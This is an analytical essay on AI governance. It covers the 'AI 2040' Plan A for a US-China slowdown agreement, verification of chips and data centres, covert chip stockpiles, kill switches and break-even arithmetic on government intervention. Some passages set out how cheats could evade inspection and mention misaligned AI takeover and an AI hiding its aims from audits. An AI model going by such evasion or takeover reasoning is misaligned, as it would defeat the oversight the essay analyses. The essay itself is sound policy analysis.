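The standard objection to acting alone is that it hands China the lead. Investors warned that the Fable 5 freeze gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. The freeze was too short to test this, and it restricted sales more than research. But the objection is stronger against a long limit on research. Amodei puts the American lead at only 6 to 12 months, and a government that lost it would have less to bargain with. Forethought points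 out that a smaller lead gives the United States more reason to race, so a domestic slowdown could end in a panicked race.

The argument depends on how much Chinese developers gain from following American ones. The table assumes a lead of nine months at today's pace and uses invented shares for this gain to show how long China would take to close the lead.

| Share of China's pace that depends on America's | If America halves its pace | If America stops |
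|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 9 months |
| 40% | 30 months | 15 months |
| 80% | 7.5 years | almost 4 years |

If Kokotajlo is right and the share is high, America could slow down for years and still be ahead when China replied to its invitation. If the share is low, America would have a year or two to get an agreement. The share would probably change. Chinese companies would have less to copy as they caught up, so overtaking would be harder than catching up. But they might also put more money into their own research once American models stopped improving so quickly.

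The objection also applies to some rules much more than others. Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections would delay American companies only slightly, so the government could adopt them without knowing the share. A strict limit on research compute would use up the lead, so before imposing one, the government would want good evidence of how quickly Chinese developers could advance on their own.

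## An agreement between governments to slow down

The United States could limit AI research without giving up its lead if China did the same. Neither government would trust the other to comply, so each would need a way to check. They would also need some protection in case the deal failed. *AI 2040* contains the most detailed design for such an agreement and assumes that both sides will try to cheat.

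### Plan A step by step

In the scenario, a series of alarming models in the late 2020s convinces the American president that no country can control the race alone, and the president proposes joint rules to China. According to Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post, the AI Futures Project thinks China could plausibly accept, because Chinese leaders would have much the same fears as the Americans and an enforced tie would suit China, which is behind.

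Development would first pause while the two governments took control of the chips. New chips are easier to control than existing ones because only a few companies design them, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few manufacturers can make them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The governments would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check that they complied.

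They would then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide because they are so large and use so much electricity. Inspectors could trace the rest through the sales records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. The project expects them to find about 98.5 per cent. Both countries would move these chips to licensed data centres, which the project calls "whitesites", and let each other's auditors in.

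Once each government could see what the other's data centres were doing, the two would set a ceiling on how capable AI could be and raise it together. Companies like OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models below the ceiling. Each country would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator. Other countries would follow the same rules in return for access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the new wealth.

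Companies would also have to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, though their customers' conversations would stay private. Publication would make violations easier to spot and help slower companies catch up. The project also hopes that companies will put less effort into finding better algorithms if they can't keep them secret. This may not work well, because many researchers like to publish, and a company that moves first still gains something. A podcast host reports that a member of the project conceded this point and said that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

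The agreement also limits economic growth. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years, which could start another arms race. *AI 2040* therefore restricts AI-run industry to monitored zones and caps the growth of robot and chip production at a factor of four each year. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots and as much computing power as 5 billion H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that people often use as a unit of computing power.)

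In the mid-2030s, both countries would stop raising the limit on AI capabilities once it reached the level of human experts, and the AIs would work under close supervision during the pause. If alignment research succeeds, people would give the AIs the final say over a few matters, such as nuclear weapons, around 2040, while human leaders would keep control of ordinary policy. An AI could then refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup.

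### Checking that both sides comply

Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. Counting chips isn't enough, because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. But letting foreign inspectors read everything on the chips would expose customers' data and perhaps military secrets.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a way around this. The two countries would install simple devices in their data centres, built only for verification. They would also set up a separate data centre that both had checked, which could run computations on private data without revealing it. For example, a device might record some of what a group of chips was doing, and the shared data centre could test whether the record matched a permitted use. The report concludes that with a serious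 effort, governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years, without speculative technology. According to the report, some other AI activities would probably be harder to verify.

Alexander is a little more optimistic and thinks the equipment could be ready in one to two years. Until then, more physical inspections could make up for some of what the devices can't do. The cost shouldn't be much of an obstacle. 80,000 Hours estimates that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that later expenses would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. For a $20 billion data centre, that is $20 million to $200 million.

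Confidential verification could be useful even without a slowdown. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends it to ease the tension that could lead to an arms race. A government that can see what its rival is doing has less reason to assume the worst.

The capability ceiling may be harder to verify than the chips. The reader who imagined an overworked American safety agency also described how models might gradually exceed the ceiling. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its model smoother to use. The model also seems smarter, though its scores on standard tests barely change. By the time American officials raise the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. The matter isn't worth a diplomatic crisis, so everyone lets it go. Enough steps like this could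 take the world past the ceiling without anyone clearly breaking the agreement.

### Hidden chips

A cheating government could run a covert project on chips that inspectors miss. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, based on its models of AI progress and of secret sites.

The hidden stock would still be large in absolute terms. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Running at half speed, 1.5 million H100s could do that in about eight days. The project's claim is therefore compatible with cheats training a good model. It depends on an intelligence explosion needing far more computing power than that would take, and on the open projects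 staying far ahead. By 2032 the United States alone could have more than 3,000 times as much computing power as the covert project.

The table uses invented numbers to show what could make the decade much shorter. It gives the number of years until the covert project's chips are enough, if the project keeps the same chips and better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power it needs.

| Computing power needed at the start | Need halves every 6 months | Need halves every year | Need halves every 2 years |
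|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times what the project has | 3 years | 7 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 times | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 10,000 times | 7 years | 13 years | 27 years |

If inspectors missed 3 per cent of the chips instead of 1.5, the covert project would have twice as many. That would shorten its wait by only one halving, or a year in the middle column. The pace of algorithmic progress matters much more. In the middle row, a project that expected to wait ten years would wait only five if algorithms improved twice as fast.

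Publishing research could therefore help cheats, who could use every improvement without having to discover it. Plan A is meant to offset this by slowing algorithmic progress for everyone. A contributor to the same discussion said one reason to limit algorithms rather than chips is that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects.

A single discovery could be worse than steady progress. By one rough estimate, the human brain does about as much computing as one H100. If someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, the hidden chips could run at least 1.5 million human-level minds. The commenter who cited the estimate imagined one such mind running at 100 times human speed, living through 25 years in three months. The project could then copy that mind and train the copies in thousands of fields.

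Nobody knows how to build anything like this, and estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously. Still, the brain shows that such efficiency is physically possible. If researchers ever achieved it in software, inspectors would have to find almost every chip in the world, which they couldn't do under Plan A.

### If the deal breaks down

The agreement might also collapse openly, and the compute overhang would then speed up the renewed race. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that by then the world could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when the deal began.

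If the deal collapses, the project's remedy is to destroy the data centres built since the agreement. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, each could build its new data centres where its rival could easily attack them without killing many people or striking the builder's homeland. The United States might build in Mongolia, next to China, and China in Canada, next to the United States. After the destruction, both countries would have roughly the chips they had at the start.

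Letting governments destroy each other's data centres if the deal ends creates several problems. Someone has to decide when the deal is over, and a false alarm could destroy data centres worth trillions of dollars. A country might also move some chips out of reach before breaking the agreement. Even one per cent of America's 2032 allowance would be 50 million H100s, over 30 times the estimate for a covert project. Investors may not want to pay for buildings that a foreign government can blow up.

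The threat would also become harder to carry out as the economy came to depend on the new data centres. In *AI 2040*, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and the rest live on a dividend that AI pays for. Destroying the data centres at that point would destroy most of the economy. This gives both governments a strong reason to keep the deal, but each might doubt that the other would use its kill switch.

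Even if the remedy worked perfectly, people would keep what they had learned. Better algorithms would let the old chips do more than before, but people would also know more about alignment.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, objects to letting computing power grow at all under such an agreement. He argues that on the default course, a shortage of computing power might prevent an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction might then be only 10 per cent. If a deal let chips accumulate and then failed, the extra chips could cause an explosion that would never have happened without the deal.

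Davidson's objection is much stronger for people who think the default course is fairly safe, as two examples with invented numbers illustrate. Suppose first that the risk is 10 per cent without a deal, 5 per cent under a deal that holds and 40 per cent after one that collapses. The deal is then worth making only if its chance of collapse is below about 14 per cent. A deal with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year would exceed that limit within ten years, when its total chance of collapse would be 18 per cent. If the risks are instead 50, 15 and 70 per cent, the deal is worth making as long as its chance of collapse is below about 64 per cent.

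If the kill switches worked, and the risk after a collapse returned to the original 10 per cent, the first deal would be worth making no matter how likely it was to fail. So the case for Plan A, at least among optimists, depends heavily on whether the governments could and would destroy the chips.

Davidson's argument also assumes that a faster explosion is much more dangerous. Speed may matter less than how much people know about alignment when the explosion begins. If they used the years of the deal well, a fast explosion afterwards might be safer than a slower one today. People and AIs would also have some influence over the explosion's speed, even with plenty of chips.

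### Limiting the chips or stopping the research

One variant of Plan A would sharply restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve. *Additional research for Plan A* describes this as the more enforceable option, since chips are easier to control than ideas. It would also leave fewer extra chips to worry about if the deal broke down. But better algorithms would help covert projects, and those projects' hidden chips would make up a larger share of the world's computing power.

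MIRI proposed a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, measured by the total number of operations, and ban dangerous research. The coalition would track AI chips to check that countries were complying. People could keep using today's AI systems during the halt.

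Members of the coalition would gather their chips in declared data centres, where inspectors could check that the chips were used only for permitted work. An unmonitored site could have at most the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Repeating one of the largest training runs of 2025 with so few chips would take nearly 2,000 years. One reader thought the limit was too strict, since training runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe.

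The ban on research explains why MIRI might still want a limit this low. If better algorithms halved the necessary computing power every year, then after about 11 years a site with 16 chips could do the equivalent of that training run in one year. If progress were four times slower, this would take about 44 years. A halt meant to last for decades therefore has to slow research as well as limit chips, or keep lowering the limit.

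The three designs differ mainly in what they let grow.

| | Plan A | Variant that limits chips | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Grows under joint control | Grows very little | Gathered in monitored data centres, with limits on training |
| Algorithms | Public, but regulators slow their progress | Keep improving, with fewer chips for experiments | Ban on dangerous research |
| Capability | Rises in steps to expert level | Rises as algorithms improve | Stays near today's level |
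| Hidden chips | A tiny share of the world's total | A larger share, running better algorithms | A larger share, but algorithms improve slowly |
| A collapse of the deal | Very dangerous unless the new chips are destroyed | Fewer extra chips, but better algorithms | Few extra chips and little algorithmic progress |

MIRI's draft looks safest in the last row, but it would require the most from governments. They would have to give up most of the growth expected under Plan A and decide which research is dangerous. That decision might be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because researchers can do some of the work with very little equipment.

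### What each government would have to accept

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A avoids the hardest part of the negotiations. Even if both governments fear a catastrophe, they still have to agree on who stays ahead, who sets the ceiling, who inspects data centres with military links and who gets the gains. Plan A attracts China by giving it algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the front. He thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But if the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as a way of holding China back.

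A compromise might be possible if both governments were frightened enough of a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government values winning the race at 100, losing it at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. Suppose also that America has a 70 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and that the risk of catastrophe under the deal is 15 per cent, roughly Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A. The table shows how dangerous each government would have to think the race was before it preferred a deal.

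| Type of deal | Value to America | Value to China | America prefers it if the race's risk is above | China prefers it if the race's risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America keeps a large lead | 80 | 35 | 11% | 32% |
| America keeps a small lead | 70 | 50 | 22% | 3% |
| Parity | 60 | 60 | 33% | 0% |

If both governments thought the race carried a 25 per cent risk, China would reject the deal with a large American lead, America would reject parity, and both would accept the compromise. At 10 per cent, there is no deal in the table that both would accept, while at 40 per cent both would accept any of the three. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest when leaders think the danger is modest. It would be weaker after a serious accident, or if better evidence convinced leaders that they might lose control of their own AI.

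Even frightened governments would have some reason to cheat. One commenter on *AI 2040* pointed out that fear would lead them to agree on a lower ceiling, but that each could still gain an advantage by slightly exceeding it. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would benefit from breaking them. A government would be unwise to rely on this, so it would still need verification that could catch the other side cheating early enough for it to respond.

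The limits on industry could be as hard to negotiate as the ceiling. If each country were allowed the same number of robots per person, China would lose some of its lead. If the limits reflected how many robots each country already had, the United States would probably object. The negotiators would also have to agree on what a robot is. They could leave this for a later agreement, since these limits matter much less in the first year or two.

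Markets would also make a deal harder. Investors might not believe that the first shutdown was temporary, and share prices could fall sharply as soon as the president announced it. The benefits would take years to appear, so the president would need to be either very sure of the plan or very frightened.

### What arms control suggests

New START shows that bitter rivals can inspect each other's nuclear weapons. It allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year at each other's bases. But the treaty broke down in the dispute over Ukraine, so good verification does not protect an agreement from every political crisis. The treaty also set equal limits for two countries whose nuclear arsenals were already roughly equal. Under an AI agreement, either the leading country would have to let the other catch up, or the other would have to accept staying behind.

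The early nuclear negotiations were closer to this. In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its Baruch Plan offered to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union refused. The first treaty to limit the two countries' strategic missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. An agreement that took 26 years would come too late if superintelligence is only a few years away. Relations between the United States and China are better in some ways than US-Soviet relations were in the late 1940s, which gives a little more hope.

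Kokotajlo sees a partial precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the leading power accepted some restraint to get a deal. He also thinks a government has more reason to restrain itself over AI, which could turn on it, than over its nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to.

Kokotajlo's favorite comparison is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. The two had been close to enemies, and the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project throughout, but their staffs planned the war together and stayed in constant contact. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working like this under Plan A, adjusting the rules as they learn more. The wartime allies had an obvious common enemy, though, and their cooperation broke down soon after they defeated it. Officials in Washington and Beijing would have to see uncontrolled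 AI as a similar threat.

### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but their aims are much more modest than a slowdown. At a White House summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

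The incident channel would need some of the same groundwork as a larger agreement. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other and hire technical staff to do it. He suggests that they might notify each other if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

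Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees some value in talks that help both governments understand the risks.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi would take the Dialogue further when they met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also promised to keep competing with China. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

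Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* says that the Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

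The next day Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI because it might be "too super". In September he had been reluctant to add any. But WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would work.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as planned. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had presented their meeting as part of the Dialogue. Press accounts of the summit don't mention a separate session where officials or technical experts compared testing methods.

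Nothing the two leaders have announced would limit training, count chips or let inspectors into data centres. The promise about military operations would be hard to verify, since an outsider can't easily tell whether a person or an AI made a decision. It also doesn't cover accidents inside AI companies, such as the July attack on Hugging Face.

Some American policies would get in the way of Plan A. At the same press conference, Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would rule out putting them in Mongolia. The chip restrictions may also make joint control of the chip supply harder to establish. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it is building its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. The more chips China makes for itself, the more an agreement would depend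 on inspecting Chinese factories and records.

Before the summit, China had threatened countermeasures over the latest restrictions. Its suspension of a ban on exporting critical minerals to the United States was due to expire at the end of November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and that their trade truce was due to run until 10 January 2027.

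## Weighing bad government action against a poor default

The American government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is good reason to worry about bad government action. But an intervention that goes badly can still turn out better than the default course would have. So the more dangerous someone thinks the default course is, the more risk of government failure they should be willing to accept.

### The break-even point

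Let D be the risk of catastrophe on the default course, G the risk if governments intervene well, and B the risk if they intervene badly. If q is the chance that they do it badly, the overall risk under intervention is (1 − q)·G + q·B. As long as B is higher than G, intervention is safer than the default course when

q < (D − G)/(B − G)

People who agree on how likely the government is to bungle an intervention can still disagree about whether it should act. Suppose a pessimist puts D at 50 per cent, G at 15 and B at 70. Intervention is then worthwhile if the chance of bungling is below about 64 per cent, the same limit as for a deal with these risks. For an optimist who puts D at 10 per cent, G at 5 and B at 30, the limit is only 20 per cent. If both put the chance of bungling at 40 per cent, the pessimist thinks intervention would cut the risk from 50 to 37 per cent, while the optimist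 thinks it would raise the risk from 10 to 15 per cent.

The estimate of the default course does most of the work. The table keeps the pessimist's other two numbers and changes only D.

| Risk on the default course | Intervention is safer if the chance of bungling is below |
|---|---|
| 15% or less | never safer |
| 20% | 9% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 60% | 82% |
| above 70% | always safer |

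Lowering D from 50 to 40 per cent reduces the limit by 18 points. Raising B by 10 points instead would reduce it by about 10, and raising G by 10 points would reduce it by about 8. So people who argue only about how incompetent the government is may disagree mainly about D.

D should also include whatever governments would do on the default course once something went badly wrong. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander asks opponents of Plan A what they expect the government to do when the crisis becomes obvious, and whether they would prefer it. thezvi argues that people who have no good tools for steering AI will use bad ones. Suppose the optimist's estimate of 10 per cent applies only if the government stays out of the way, but there is a 40 per cent chance that it panics and improvises a response with a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe. D is then 16 per cent, and the limit on bungling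 rises from 20 to 44 per cent. A plan prepared in advance helps only if officials use it when they panic.

### The odds that Plan A's authors give

In its announcement, the AI Futures Project calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". The project told 80,000 Hours that something like Plan A has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and that even if it does, the risk of catastrophe is about 15 per cent.

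If Plan A would cut the risk from 50 to 15 per cent and had a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, that chance would reduce the overall risk by about 2 to 7 percentage points.

In a supplement to *AI 2040*, Eli Lifland compared the courses by estimating each plan's chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and its chance of leading to a great future, assuming that someone attempts it from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the estimates. Subtracting from these estimates gives the bad and mediocre columns below. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates.

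| Course | Misaligned AI takes over | No takeover, but not a great future | Great future | Chance that the course happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 28% | 30% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Plan B | 50% | 25% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Plan C with domestic regulation | 55% | 20% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Plan C by the leading company alone | 60% | 20% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Plan D | 75% | 15% | 10% | 25–50% |

If Plan D is the default, someone who accepts these figures has little reason to fear bungling Plan A. Plan A's 28 per cent risk is a median across different ways of carrying it out, so it allows for some mistakes. Even if that figure applied only to a well-run plan, and a bungled one carried a 90 per cent risk, Plan A would still be safer than Plan D if the chance of bungling was below 76 per cent.

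According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover under Plan D, the default, at 90 per cent, but Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, who also co-wrote Plan A, puts it at 45. If the risk is 45 per cent on the default course, 28 under a good intervention and 70 under a bad one, the highest chance of a bad intervention at which intervening still lowers the risk falls to about 40 per cent. Greenblatt could therefore have good reason to worry about who would carry out Plan A.

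### How badly each plan could fail

Greenblatt thinks Plan A would work reasonably well even if it were carried out poorly. In comments that thezvi quotes, he says that verification and very strong transparency would help a lot even without the rest of the plan, and that a poor version could develop into a better one. This is plausible for the transparency rules, since outsiders can use whatever the companies publish even if regulators are slow to act. It is less plausible for the growth in computing power, because a government that carried out only part of the plan, letting chips pile up without building the kill switches, would make a collapse more dangerous.

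Plan B could go wrong more easily. Hamamoto reports that the authors fear politicians would keep the sabotage and drop the slowdown. The world would then have all the dangers of a race, more concentrated power and an earlier conflict with China. Plan S has an advantage here, because a well-meaning regulator with little expertise would be less likely to botch a simple ban than a system of rising capability limits. Someone who distrusts regulators more than treaties could reasonably choose Plan S, even though the authors expect a shutdown to break down within a decade or so.

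### Counting tyranny as well as extinction

So far we have treated all catastrophes as equally bad. But a government might prevent extinction by gaining permanent control over everyone. We can account for this by counting lasting tyranny as w times as bad as extinction. If w is above 1, it would be better for humanity to die out than to live under the tyranny.

Let w be how bad tyranny is relative to extinction, so that w = 1 means they are equally bad. Suppose the default course carries a 40 per cent risk of extinction and a 15 per cent risk of tyranny, and intervention changes these to 15 and 30 per cent. Intervention then removes 25 percentage points of extinction risk and adds 15 points of tyranny risk, so it is better if w is below about 1.7. Now suppose both risks are 5 per cent on the default course, and intervention changes them to 3 per cent for extinction and 15 per cent for tyranny.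 It then removes 2 points of extinction risk and adds 10 points of tyranny risk, so it is better only if w is below 0.2.

Part of any rise in the risk of tyranny comes from humanity being more likely to survive. In the first example, humanity avoids extinction 60 per cent of the time on the default course, and a quarter of those futures are tyrannies. If intervention cut extinction to 15 per cent and a quarter of the surviving futures were still tyrannies, the risk of tyranny would rise from 15 to about 21 per cent. Only the remaining 9 points of the increase would come from the government being more likely to abuse its power.

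Lifland's estimates have the same pattern. Moving from Plan D to Plan A doubles the chance of a future without a takeover that still isn't great, from 15 to 30 per cent. But the share of futures without a takeover that are great also rises, from 40 to 58 per cent. Even if all the disappointing futures were tyrannies, which seems unlikely, Plan A would be better unless w was above about 3.

People can reasonably disagree about w. A dictator who no longer needed human soldiers and officials would be hard to overthrow, and if AI also cured ageing, the dictator might not die either. On the other hand, people under a tyranny could still have lives worth living, and their descendants might eventually free themselves, neither of which is possible after extinction.

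How much government action increases the risk of tyranny also depends on who would otherwise have held power. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that there is a very real chance that superintelligence would end American democracy, and he considers this a reason to want a deal. If Plan A worked as intended and reduced both risks, it would be better than the default whatever the value of w. A secret national project is much more likely to reduce one risk while increasing the other.

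### Supporting a plan and campaigning for it

A plan can be worth carrying out but not worth campaigning for, because a campaign also changes the chances of other plans. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a good plan by 2 percentage points and the chance of a bad plan by 3. The good plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 35 points, and the bad plan would increase it by 20. The campaign then lowers the risk by 0.7 points through the good plan and raises it by 0.6 through the bad one, a net reduction of only 0.1 points. If it raised the chance of the bad plan by 4 points instead, it would do more harm than good.

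When everyone's life is at stake, a tenth of a percentage point is still equivalent to saving about eight million people on average. But nobody can predict the effects of a political campaign that precisely, and a small error in either estimate would change the answer from yes to no.

Campaigns can help bad plans because most people hear only a short version of a proposal. thezvi predicted that public discussion would reduce Plan A to slowing AI down, making a deal with China, monitoring the world's computing power, threatening to destroy data centres, and expecting rapid change anyway. This version leaves out research transparency and the spread of AI to more companies and countries, which are Plan A's main protections against tyranny. A politician who heard only this version could propose the controls without the protections.

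A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement described how an election could lead to drastic government action. If AI dominates the election, candidates will try to outdo each other, and the simplest answer may win. The reader thinks that answer would be a government takeover of the AI companies, and points out that the United States has taken drastic action before, when it banned alcohol.

Campaigners hope that a detailed plan will instead make people less willing to accept a crude one. If the campaign lowered the chance of the bad plan by 1 point, it would reduce the overall risk by 0.9 points, nine times as much as in the original example. Campaigners could improve their chances by asking for measures that would be useful even if nothing else followed, such as whistleblower protections and incident reports. These measures are also harder to turn into something dangerous than a demand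 to control all the chips.

### Whether Plan A is authoritarian

After reading the details of Plan A, Ramez Naam concluded that its proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. thezvi quotes him as calling it "a recipe for authoritarianism". When someone replied that the plan has many safeguards against authoritarianism, Naam agreed that this was the intention but called the actual proposals profoundly authoritarian. He added that there was a long history of this, especially in the twentieth century. He worries more about China's oppression of people today than about runaway AI.

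Some of the powers in Plan A would be extensive, even apart from the limits on chip sales and capabilities. Hamamoto reports that within a year, every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's computing power, or about $18 million worth, would have to account for its chips. The threshold would exempt ordinary people and most businesses. But an agency looking for hidden chips would need the power to search buildings, and it would sometimes search buildings that had none.

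Plan A would also make people depend on the state for money. The dividend that replaces most wages in the scenario rises from $45,000 for each American adult in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035. People who live on such a payment can't easily strike or stop paying taxes. But AI could also take most jobs on the default course, where people might not receive a dividend.

thezvi does not endorse Plan A and accepts that it would expand government power in dangerous ways. But he thinks Naam compares it with a world where AI advances at full speed, with no major restrictions, and nothing goes seriously wrong. If superintelligence is coming, that world is not a realistic alternative. thezvi also complains that Naam calls for AI safety that preserves privacy, competition and checks on power without explaining how it would work. He finds it absurd to compare limits on computing power with fascism and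 communism, because free countries already restrict people heavily through drug laws, tax reporting and wartime controls. He asks which restrictions people would prefer: those in Plan A, or those that would follow a pandemic as bad as Covid.

The criticism is only partly fair, because Naam has a reason to expect the default course to go well. He thinks returns to AI research diminish too quickly for a runaway. If he is right, D is low, and the optimist's example shows that a modest chance of abuse is then enough to make intervention a mistake. But to use this argument against someone who puts D at 50 per cent, he must first persuade them that the number is too high. His preferred alternative is also idealised, since the audits he supports could miss an AI that hid its aims.

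thezvi makes a milder version of the same mistake when he compares the restrictions written down in Plan A with a pandemic that has actually got out of control. Governments rarely stop at the restrictions in the original plan. His own comments on Covid support this. He says he didn't expect lockdowns to settle into a state where they neither solved the problem nor ended. He would also like to repeal many of the restrictions he mentions, which suggests that governments keep such powers longer than they should. A fairer comparison would include the lockdowns that lasted too long as well as the deaths that earlier action might have prevented.

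### Buterin's two worlds

Vitalik Buterin doesn't know whether AI is a normal technology or superintelligence is near, and he thinks both sides are assuming too much. He says critics who call Plan A naive about how well people can cooperate see nothing naive in assuming that superintelligence will go well by default. They also seem untroubled that people would lose all their hard power once AI can do every task better. If he were confident that superintelligence would come early, he would call Plan A naive and every other option "naive squared".

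A simple calculation can express his uncertainty. Suppose that if superintelligence is near, intervention would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points on average, even allowing for bungling. If it isn't near, intervention would do as much harm as adding 5 points of risk, through lost growth and abuse of power. Intervention is then worthwhile if the chance that superintelligence is near is above 20 per cent. If the harm equals 15 points, the chance must be above 43 per cent. thezvi says one could argue that Plan A's downsides are small enough to justify it without much confidence in superintelligence, but he doesn't find this obvious, because the downsides would be real whether or not superintelligence is near.

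Buterin prefers to start with measures that would be useful in both worlds, an approach he calls d/acc. They include secure hardware, better pandemic protection, reliable food supplies and software that people can mathematically prove correct. These measures would also make a bad government less dangerous, since they don't give it control over anyone's computers. thezvi agrees they are worth doing but thinks they wouldn't be enough against superintelligence, and believes Buterin knows this.

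Buterin also distinguishes between kinds of pause button. Under Plan A's arrangement for destroying data centres, any of perhaps two to five actors could trigger a collapse in computing power worldwide, including their own. He considers this a big improvement on letting a few actors cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves. A government has little reason to abuse a button that would also destroy its own data centres, whereas the Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic with little harm to itself. Buterin says, however, that the arrangement has to work first.

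He comes closest to avoiding the mistake of comparing an ideal with a reality, because he regards every available plan as naive and admits that the trade-off is inescapable. But we still have to choose without knowing which world this is. Waiting for more evidence means continuing on the default course, and intervention may become impossible before the evidence is clear.

### Governments that exist only on paper

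Supporters of government action often compare real companies with an imaginary government. *AI 2040* does this on purpose, as Kokotajlo told the legal-affairs site Lawfare. This is a sensible way to find out what good policy could achieve (G), but not how likely the government is to carry it out well (q), so the scenario is much more useful for estimating G than q.

Alexander admits that readers might doubt politicians would have the will to make so many good decisions. The project's answer is that AI forecasters would advise voters, journalists and officials and convince them of which policies would work. This might happen, since people already use AI for advice. But the president has to start negotiating with China in 2029, before most of these benefits arrive. Politicians could also ignore the forecasts or choose a system that agreed with their own views.

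The AI Futures Project recommends testing plans by "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out in detail how a plan would unfold and looking for where it fails. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that people who want to muddle through should do this too, instead of just saying that things will work out. The same test could be made harder for Plan A. Someone could write a version in which the officials who suspended Fable 5 and blacklisted Anthropic have to license chips and decide which research is safe. They could then write a version of the default course with the same officials and companies. A real president would learn more from comparing these two scenarios than from comparing either with one in which everyone behaves well.

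### What the arithmetic leaves out

The break-even formula uses averages, so it can mislead when the default course is most dangerous where governments are least competent. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one with a default risk of 30 per cent and the other with 70. In each, good intervention cuts the risk by 70 per cent and bad intervention raises it by 40 per cent. The average risks then match the pessimist's figures: 50 per cent by default, 15 with good intervention and 70 with bad. The table shows what happens if the chance of bad intervention averages 50 per cent but differs between the worlds.

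| Chance of bungling in the safer world | In the more dangerous world | Average risk under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 42.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 49% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% |

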